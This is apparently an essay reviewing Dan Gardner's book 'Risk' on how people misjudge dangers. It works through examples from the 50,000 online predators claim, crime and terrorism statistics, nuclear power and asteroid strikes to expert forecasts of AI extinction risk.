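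The original question is also not entirely settled. In 2018, researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center analysed data on nearly 100,000 women with implants and reported higher rates of several connective-tissue diseases than in the general population. The FDA publicly disagreed with their conclusions, citing inconsistencies in the data. Many women also report fatigue, joint pain and brain fog, which patients call "breast implant illness". According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA reports new cases of cancer, illnesses linked to breast implants*, the FDA attributes a recent increase in such reports to growing awareness. The reports alone can't show whether women are now recognising a real illness or publicity is leading them to blame implants for common symptoms.

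### Selling fear

Companies that sell protection have a motive to frighten people. In an interview for Digital Journal's *Why we suffer from fear-mongering, who's to blame, and what to do*, Gardner points to home-alarm advertisements, which promote the fear of burglary and then offer the remedy. Sullivan mentions software sold with inflated numbers of internet predators. Drug companies can gain when the definition of a disease widens. Gardner cites a 1999 paper which calculated that new thresholds for a few common conditions would make three-quarters of Americans "diseased". He gives plenty of evidence that companies try to frighten customers, but less on how well it works.

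People with good causes exaggerate too. The US Centers for Disease Control announced that women made up 19 per cent of adult and adolescent AIDS cases in 1995, the highest proportion yet. But the number of women with AIDS had fallen slightly, and their share had risen only because the number of men had fallen faster. Some people approved of such tactics. In 1996 the *Guardian* columnist Mark Lawson wrote "The Government has lied, and I am glad" about official warnings that heterosexuals were at risk.

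The best-documented case of media and officials citing each other for a number is the claim that 50,000 predators are looking for children online at any moment. In *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales* (2006), a speech given on 20 April, the head of the US Justice Department credited the estimate to *Dateline*, an NBC television programme. When WNYC Studios' radio report *Prime Number* looked for the source, *Dateline* reporter Chris Hansen said the number came from law enforcement. He had asked Ken Lanning, a retired FBI agent, who could neither confirm nor refute it but thought it reasonable. The FBI and two research and child-protection bodies knew of no research behind it.

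Lanning had seen the figure of 50,000 before. In the early 1980s, people said that strangers abducted 50,000 American children a year, until research found that the number was 200 to 300. Later in the decade, people said that satanic cults sacrificed 50,000 victims a year, more than twice the total number of murders in the country.

Within a month of his speech, Gonzales had stopped mentioning television. On 17 May he said "It has been estimated", and ABC News' *Epidemic Online* (2006) reported his remarks under a headline about "50,000 Predators a Minute", which would literally mean 72 million a day. The figure had passed from a television programme, which credited the police, to the country's chief law officer, who credited the programme, and then to the press, which credited him.

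Gonzales also said that one child in five is solicited online. According to FAIR's *The Online Predator Scare*, 69 per cent of such solicitations involved no attempt at offline contact, and many were teasing or harassment. Under the Anchoring Rule, even people who doubt a figure like the 50,000 may still think there must be an awful lot of predators.

### Are journalists to blame?

Gardner argues that the news is frightening mainly because reporters have the same brains as everyone else. They love stories about people and find statistics dull, so the death of one child makes headlines while a long fall in child mortality doesn't. Scienceline's reviewer thought he was most lenient with journalists, perhaps because he is one. That criticism is fair of his conclusion, where he calls this less a failing of the media than a reflection of how the brain works. But in the first chapter he says that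 media companies use fear to protect their shrinking market shares, and he told Digital Journal that all the usual criticisms of the media are true.

The story of the 50,000 predators fits both views. Hansen checked the number but took an expert's failure to refute it as confirmation, which is an ordinary human error. But *To Catch a Predator* also had little to gain from a smaller number. When WNYC asked whether *Dateline* would correct the two earlier programmes that used the figure, Hansen said he didn't think anyone had decided yet.

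### Crime

Gardner argues that the rarest crimes get the most attention in the news. Center for Inquiry (2006) quotes a CBS reporter who said that when a child goes missing, "chances are good it was a convicted sex offender". This is among the least likely explanations, far less likely than the child running away, getting lost or being taken by a relative.

Even accurate reports can mislead when they treat chance as a trend. Five murders in one week in Toronto led to a flurry of stories about crime getting out of control, and the police chief blamed a soft justice system. The mathematician Jeffrey Rosenthal worked out how often this should happen by luck. If murders occur independently, at an average of 1.5 a week, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly five:

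e^(−1.5) × 1.5⁵ ÷ 5! ≈ 0.014

The chance of exactly five murders in a week is 1.4 per cent, or about once in 71 weeks. Weeks with five or more should come about once in 54. The same formula gives a 22 per cent chance of a week without any murders, but Rosenthal had never seen a headline about one. He had shown that chance alone could produce the cluster, but he had not ruled out a special cause.

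Americans have long tended to believe that crime is rising, even when it is falling. The rate of violent crime recorded by the FBI fell by about half between 1991 and 2024. Yet in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys between 1993 and 2023, at least 60 per cent of adults said that there was more crime in the country than a year earlier. In 2024, 64 per cent said so, while recorded violent crime fell by 4.5 per cent. The public isn't always wrong, though. In 2022, the government's survey of victims showed a sharp rise in violence that did not appear in the FBI's first figures.

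People usually think crime is worse nationally than in their own area, which suggests that much of the error in their views comes from what they hear rather than what they see. Partisanship seems to influence these views as well as the news. In 2024, nine in ten Republicans thought crime was rising, compared with fewer than a third of Democrats, and the Democratic share had halved in a year.

Gardner's own crime figures also need careful reading. He puts an American student's chance of being murdered at school at 0.00006 per cent and treats it as effectively zero. That is nearly true for one child, but among about 50 million pupils it comes to 30 murdered children a year. A government might therefore want to act on a risk that a parent can reasonably ignore.

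Gardner argues that fear of abduction does more harm than abduction itself, because children whose parents keep them indoors get too little exercise. This is plausible, since strangers abduct so few children, but childhood obesity has many causes, and he doesn't show how much of it results from parents' fear.

### Does coverage cause fear?

The loop depends on coverage making people more afraid. In the 1970s, George Gerbner proposed that people who watch a lot of television come to believe the world resembles it, and so overestimate violence. He called this cultivation. In 2021, Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled 406 samples from five decades of research on cultivation and found an average correlation of about 0.11 between viewing and such beliefs. Viewing therefore accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in those beliefs between people. Some of this link may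 run the other way, since fearful people may stay at home and watch more television.

Heavy coverage of a single event may matter more. Rebecca Thompson and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 Americans repeatedly between the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 and the Orlando nightclub shooting of 2016. People who had followed more coverage of the bombing were more distressed afterwards and later worried more about future violence. Those who worried more then followed more coverage of the Orlando shooting and were more distressed afterwards. This is the closest evidence for Gardner's loop, although it describes a cycle within individuals and can't prove that the coverage caused the distress.

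Media coverage can probably make people worry more about a risk without changing how common they think it is. Pachur and colleagues found that the deaths students remembered from the media contributed little to their judgments of how common each cause was. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Gardner's loop, in which the news can sustain and direct fear but rarely creates it alone.

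### Terrorism

Gardner's most striking comparison concerns terrorism. Resolute Reader's *Dan Gardner* (2009) reports it: if terrorists had carried out an attack like that of 11 September every month for a year, an American's chance of dying in one would have been about 1 in 7,750. The annual chance of dying in a car crash was 1 in 6,498. The figures imply a population of about 279 million:

- 12 attacks × 3,000 deaths = 36,000 deaths, and 279 million ÷ 36,000 = 7,750
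- 279 million ÷ 6,498 = about 43,000 road deaths

Gardner's sums are right, but they are less reassuring than he intends. Terrorists would be killing 36,000 people a year, more than twice as many as ordinary murderers did at the time, which would be a serious problem. The comparison is a better argument for taking road deaths seriously. It does show that actual terrorism was far from a leading cause of death, since one such attack in a year gives a 1 in 93,000 chance of being killed.

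Averages also depend heavily on which years are counted. According to Time's *Why We Shouldn't Exaggerate the Scale of Terrorism*, an American's annual chance of being killed by a terrorist at home was one in four million since 1970, but one in 50 million since the 2001 attacks. The blog Slate Star Codex objects that leaving out the worst day makes no sense when most of the harm comes from rare, huge events. Similarly, counting from the day after Haiti's 2010 earthquake could make furniture look deadlier there than earthquakes.

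Gardner's monthly scenario avoids this mistake because it includes the worst attack and multiplies it by 12. An even worse attack is possible, but Schneier says in *The Comparative Risk of Terrorism* that no reasonable terrorism scenario comes close to the more than 3,000 Americans killed by cars every month. A commentary from the Cato Institute adds that hardly any other attack anywhere has done a tenth of the damage of 11 September. This argument is reasonable for a country as large as the United States, but less so for a small one. On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel, which has just under 10 million inhabitants. That is about 1 in 8,000, nearly the odds in Gardner's imaginary year and several times Israel's annual road toll.

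A low death toll might also be the result of successful precautions. A reader of Slate Star Codex points out that if an official had refused visas to the right hijackers in 2001, nobody would have known what the refusal had prevented. A year with few deaths therefore doesn't show that security is useless. But the same reasoning could justify any amount of spending, so one has to test the measures themselves. In 2015, undercover investigators got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

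Others object that a murder does more harm than an accident, because violence spreads and can undermine public order. Gardner partly agrees. He contrasts a boy who drowns while his mother tries to save him with a boy whose mother beats him to death, and says that people demand punishment for the second death even if the killer threatens nobody else. He also cites the view that this urge to punish evolved because it deters wrongdoers. Hardly anyone is angry about radon, a natural radioactive gas that Gardner says kills about 41,000 people a year in America and the European Union. It seems reasonable to spend more on preventing a murder than an accidental death. But that doesn't justify overestimating the chance of being murdered, and terrorists benefit when people do. Fear can also cause more deaths, as it may have done on American roads after the September 11 attacks.

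The most damaging example may be the Iraq war. Someone using Head would take the six-step case for invasion from the beginning and ask how likely each step was. Gardner argues that Gut starts at the end, with the ruined American city, and that the horror of this image keeps people from thinking about the steps needed to get there. The White House encouraged this reaction by warning that the "smoking gun" might be a "mushroom cloud".

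A small probability isn't enough to dismiss the case for war, however. With even odds at each step (1 in 64 overall) and 200,000 people dead at the end, the expected loss would be about 3,100 lives, slightly more than on 11 September. Whether that justified a war would depend on how much harm the war did and how much of the risk it removed. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Inspectors then found that Saddam Hussein had not restarted his nuclear weapons programme, so the war had removed very little risk.

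## What does the book imply for new technologies and unprecedented disasters?

People can count past murders, car crashes and cancers, but a new technology has almost no record, and some of the disasters people fear most have never happened. That makes it much harder to say whether fear of these technologies and disasters is out of proportion.

### Nuclear power and the dread factor

In the late 1970s, Slovic's team asked experts and ordinary people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Both groups correctly said that nuclear power killed the fewest people of anything on the list. Gardner reports in *Nothing More Than Feelings* that the experts ranked it 20th for risk, but most laypeople ranked it first. The groups were small, with only 15 experts, and one of the three lay groups, members of an Oregon business club, ranked nuclear power eighth.

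The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths, but the laypeople's often didn't. Slovic had also asked about qualities such as whether people chose the risk and whether it threatened future generations. People tended to dread risks they saw as catastrophic, involuntary and unfair. Slovic called this cluster the dread factor, and it was by far the best predictor of how people reacted to a technology.

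Gardner doubts that such answers reveal people's real reasons, since Head (conscious reasoning) may have made them up. Someone may call nuclear power uncontrollable because it already frightens them. Slovic told Gardner that in the 1970s the team had "no real appreciation for the unconscious, automatic system of thought".

A more charitable reading of the lay rankings is that people did consider consequences but may have had the wrong facts about reactors. When Slovic's team asked how many people would die in a particularly disastrous year, many laypeople gave figures in the tens of thousands or more for nuclear power. Deaths in an average year are a poor measure of a technology that would do most of its harm in one rare accident. Still, their guesses were probably too high, since Gardner puts the estimated toll of the Chernobyl meltdown at 9,000 in the book's opening pages, which AbeBooks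 reproduces.

The rankings changed little between 1978 and 2013. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) asked 75 Americans online in 2013 about the same 30 items. The order of perceived risk correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 order. Nuclear power ranked second, behind handguns, and had the highest dread score, 5.28 out of 7.

The effect of unfamiliarity is less clear. Gardner thinks it especially important, because new things grab people's attention until they get used to them. In the 2013 survey, newer things seemed riskier once Fox-Glassman and Weber controlled for the other qualities, but that result is shaky because the survey covered 30 items and the nine qualities overlapped. Newness is also only one part of what Slovic called the "unknown" factor, which includes delayed effects and dangers that the people exposed to them don't understand. Things that scored high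 on the whole factor seemed less risky. For example, people thought the risks of food colouring were much less well understood than those of handguns, but they were far more worried about handguns.

Nuclear power had become more familiar. In 1978 it was an outlier on the unknown factor, and by 2013 it ranked only tenth. If unfamiliarity had been the main cause of the fear, the fear should have fallen more over those 35 years.

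Fear also poorly predicted what people wanted done. Those who had rated the risks said, on average, that nuclear power should be 2.5 times safer and cars nearly eight times safer, while they would accept handguns more or less as they were. Gardner worries that misplaced fear misdirects effort, but these people wanted the biggest improvement in cars, which they dreaded much less than nuclear power.

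If a new technology becomes a political cause, giving everybody the same facts may not bring their views closer together. In 2007, Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues asked Americans about nanotechnology, which works with matter at a microscopic scale. Most knew little or nothing about it but still gave a view of its risks and benefits. At first these views followed no pattern. The researchers then gave people a short, balanced account of the risks and benefits. Those who favoured individualism or hierarchy became keener on the technology, while those who favoured equality or community became more worried.

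### Asteroids

Gardner's main example of a danger people fear too little is an asteroid strike. In 2004 he attended a conference in Tenerife where astronomers discussed the odds, which depend heavily on the asteroid's size.

| Width of asteroid | Likely effect | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | Flattens everything within 10 km | 1 in 250 | about 1 in 3 |
| 100 metres | Explodes like 80 million tons of dynamite | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
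| 300 metres | Devastates an area the size of a small country | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 10 km | Wipes out humanity | – | 1 in a million |

(For the smallest size Gardner gives 1 in 2.5 per century, because he simply multiplies the yearly chance by 100.)

Astronomers were on course to find 90 per cent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, for about $4 million a year. They wanted another $300 million to $400 million over ten years to find 90 per cent of those wider than 140 metres, but couldn't get it.

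Risk analysts call such strikes low-probability/high-consequence events. Gardner's test for them has three parts: how likely the event is, how much harm it would do and how much protection would cost. A cheap precaution against a very unlikely disaster can be worth buying when an expensive one isn't. He doesn't work through the sum, but it is easy to do roughly. American regulators at the time valued preventing a death at about $7 million, so a $400 million survey would have to save about 57 lives on average. With a 1-in-500 chance of a 300-metre strike in a century, the break-even point is:

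57 × 500 = 28,500 deaths per strike

The survey would therefore be worth its cost if a typical strike would kill about 30,000 people and the warning would save them. That seems likely enough for an asteroid that could devastate a small country, even though many of that size would land in the sea or on empty land. But the calculation leaves out the cost of acting on the warning, by deflecting the asteroid or moving people out of its way.

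The philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the general rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. At the same cost, a strike that would kill a million people would justify the survey at odds of about 1 in 17,500 a century.

Gardner argues that people don't apply this test because nothing about asteroids engages Gut. Asteroids are rocks, so there is nobody to be angry with. There is also no memorable example, because hardly anyone saw the one large modern impact, which flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest in 1908. Slovic told the astronomers that it would be hard to generate concern without an "identifiable, certain, imminent, dreadful threat". Gardner says that by the time there was such a threat, it would probably be too late.

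This was too pessimistic about what governments would do. NASA's annual spending on planetary defence has since grown to well over $100 million, and in 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. In 2013, a 20-metre asteroid injured more than 1,000 people in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, which may have helped by giving people the example they had lacked. People also seem able to take the danger seriously without feeling afraid. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 62 per cent of Americans wanted monitoring asteroids to be a top priority for NASA, compared with 18 per cent for sending people to Mars.

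Gardner ends his chapter with the Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed 230,000 people three weeks after the conference. Nothing like it had happened there in recorded history. The example is powerful, but a disaster happening doesn't prove that preparing for it was sensible beforehand, just as winning the lottery doesn't prove that buying the ticket was a good investment. Several expert reports had already recommended a warning system because it would be cheap, which is better evidence that preparing was sensible.

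### A nuclear bomb in a city

Terrorists have never exploded a nuclear weapon, yet the idea frightens people far more than an asteroid strike does. People evidently don't need to remember an example of a danger to fear it, if it involves a villain and a word as frightening as "nuclear".

Scienceline's reviewer found Gardner's treatment of this danger hard to accept. Gardner insists on statistics throughout the book, but here he writes that "in the absence of data" all anyone can do is study how such weapons are made and obtained, and then "make a judgment call".

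It isn't really a contradiction. Nobody can count attacks that haven't happened, and studying the obstacles to building a bomb is still a job for Head. The trouble is that careful people can do this and get wildly different answers. In 2004 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade more likely than not. In 2008 another political scientist, John Mueller, listed 20 hurdles that terrorists would have to clear. If they had an even chance at each, their chance of clearing them all would be:

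0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

If a group had a one-in-three chance of clearing each hurdle, its chance of clearing them all would be about 1 in 3.5 billion. The odds would be far higher if some hurdles were merged, or if a group able to clear the first ten would probably clear the rest. Ten years without an attack fits Mueller's view better than Allison's, but not decisively, because Allison's odds also left a large chance of no attack.

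Gardner's final advice is to go with Head whenever it disagrees with Gut. That works for choosing between a plane and a car, because there are crash statistics for both. But when an estimate depends on how likely each step seems, Gut can influence every number in it, and the book offers no way to detect this. The reviewer was right to be uneasy, even if "judgment call" honestly describes what remains.

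### Predictions that failed

In the last chapter, Gardner turns from neglected disasters to ones that were predicted but never happened. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s no matter what anyone did. Two years later he imagined about four billion deaths in the 1980s, 65 million of them American. Instead, birth rates fell and food production soared.

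Gardner is not quite right when he says that governments didn't adopt the emergency population measures that Ehrlich and others wanted. India sterilised about six million men in 1976, many of them under pressure, and China introduced its one-child policy a few years later. These measures probably weren't what prevented mass famine, because China's birth rate had already fallen steeply and India avoided famine largely through better crops. The measures strengthen Gardner's case, because the fear itself led to serious abuses.

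But a prediction can fail because people acted on the warning. Gardner calls the millennium bug a "bust", although companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing their computers. Some countries that did much less also had few problems, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary, but the lack of problems doesn't show how much. A list of failed predictions is also limited evidence about human extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

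Gardner thinks the present seems unusually dangerous partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students an account of an 1814 war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those told Britain had won put it at 57.2 per cent. Asking people to ignore what they knew didn't remove the effect.

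Gardner applies this to the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote in 2003 that the world had become much more dangerous since his daughter's birth. She was born in 1985, when the superpowers had enough nuclear weapons to kill half of humanity and many people expected a war. Gardner argues that Friedman forgot how frightening the Cold War had been because he knew it had ended peacefully. The argument is convincing, but it also weakens the reassurance that Gardner takes from history. If nuclear war was a real possibility in 1985, the long rise in life expectancy was partly luck. Hindsight may also make Ehrlich look more foolish than he was.

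Gardner cites Philip Tetlock to show how badly experts predict. Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts over about 20 years, and Gardner says random guesses would have beaten them. *Superforecasting* (2015), which Gardner wrote with Tetlock, gives a more careful account. The average expert did about as well as chance, but the experts fell into two groups. Those who fitted everything to one big idea did no better than guessing, and did worse on longer-range questions. Those who drew on many sources and readily changed their minds beat chance, though not by much. Accuracy also fell towards chance on questions about events three to five years ahead.

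That is an equally good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom and of progress. In the same chapter, Gardner quotes the economic historian Robert Fogel's belief that half of today's college students will live to be 100. Fogel may be right, but he is forecasting most of a century ahead.

Gardner also presents the astronomer Martin Rees as much less gloomy than the marketing of his book on the dangers of science suggests. Rees wanted a question mark at the end of the British title, *Our Final Century*, and the American publisher changed "century" to "hour". In an interview, Rees said that for most people "there's never been a better time to be alive". But Gardner's chapter doesn't mention that Rees's book gave civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. The two views are compatible, since life can be better than ever while the chance of civilisation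 collapsing is also higher.

At the start of *Risk*, Gardner groups "genetically enhanced bio-weapons" with nanotechnology that turns everything into "grey goo" and physics experiments that create a black hole. The bio-weapons don't belong with the other two. In an endnote on grey goo, Gardner quotes the science writer Oliver Morton, who wanted more evidence than the fact that it breaks no laws of physics, since invisible rabbits don't break any either. That is a fair test, and engineered germs pass it much more easily than grey goo does. By 2005, scientists had built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. These experiments show that some of the steps toward an attack are possible, but not how likely an attack is.

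### Artificial intelligence

Gardner published *Risk* long before the current boom in artificial intelligence (AI), but he has written about AI since. In *The History of Technology is Most Relevant*, an essay in his newsletter *PastPresentFuture*, he complains that the public debate almost entirely ignores history. AI has already been through several cycles of excitement and disappointment. He writes that people greet new technologies with visions of heaven or hell, but the results are more complicated and less dramatic. In another essay, *In humanity’s dance with technology, people lead. Always*, he argues that people can choose whether and how to adopt AI.

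The newsletter essay doesn't discuss whether AI could cause human extinction, so it gives no grounds for counting Gardner on either side of that argument. His history is a useful warning against both kinds of hype, but we can't infer much about the limits of today's far more capable systems from earlier disappointments. Nuclear weapons also don't fit the pattern well, because the muddled reality of the past 80 years could still end in the catastrophe people imagined in 1945, and choosing not to own a bomb wouldn't protect anyone from a nuclear war.

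Others have applied the psychology in Gardner's book to AI and reached opposite conclusions. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that prophecies of AI doom come from psychological biases, because disasters are "cheap to play out in the probability-free zone of our imaginations". By the Rule of Typical Things, a detailed story about a machine that escapes control seems more likely than it should, and *Frankenstein* has made the plot familiar. Companies may also gain from such stories, because a product that might transform the world sounds like a good investment. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of the hype around ChatGPT, quotes the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, describing the transition to superintelligence as perhaps the most important, hopeful "and scary" project in history.

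The opposite argument is that people worry too little because they have no examples to recall. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made it in a 2008 essay on how biases affect judgments of global risks. Nobody has lived through an extinction, so by the Example Rule it will seem less likely than it is. In a 2023 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, the writer Darren McKee discussed why the public fails to imagine what could go wrong with AI. Habituation could also make people worry too little. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes how talk of extinction died down once people were using AI for work, school and planning birthday parties.

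Research on public opinion partly supports both sides. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, as Pinker would expect. But people were much more concerned about immediate harms, for which examples are easier to find, than about catastrophe, and reading about catastrophe didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms.

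AI also divides experts from the public, and the gap looks like the one Slovic found for nuclear power. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of all adults. Slovic's experts could cite death tolls, but AI experts have no comparable record for the dangers that matter most here, and many of them earn their living from the technology.

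Neither bias shows how large the danger is, because people can be right to fear or ignore something even when their reasons are bad. Experts also disagree widely about the size of the risk. In 2022, Tetlock helped run a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, estimated the chances of global disasters. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, specialists said 12 per cent and superforecasters about 2 per cent. Months of argument between the two groups did little to close the gap. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress, expecting it to take much longer than it did to reach gold-medal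 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers, because we have no similar past events to count and no established theory from which to calculate the odds. They accept that concrete evidence may arrive too late, but point out that governments must set priorities and give little time to possibilities such as alien invasion. Price's rule supports more caution, but on its own it would let anybody justify a precaution by imagining a bad enough outcome. Gardner's third question, about cost, helps in choosing between precautions. Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the odds of disaster are quite low, while a long halt to all development would need much stronger evidence.

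The superforecasters' 2 per cent figure for AI is about ten times the chance that Gardner gives for a 300-metre asteroid strike in a century. But the AI figure rests on judgment, while astronomers calculated their odds by counting asteroids and craters, and could improve them by counting more.
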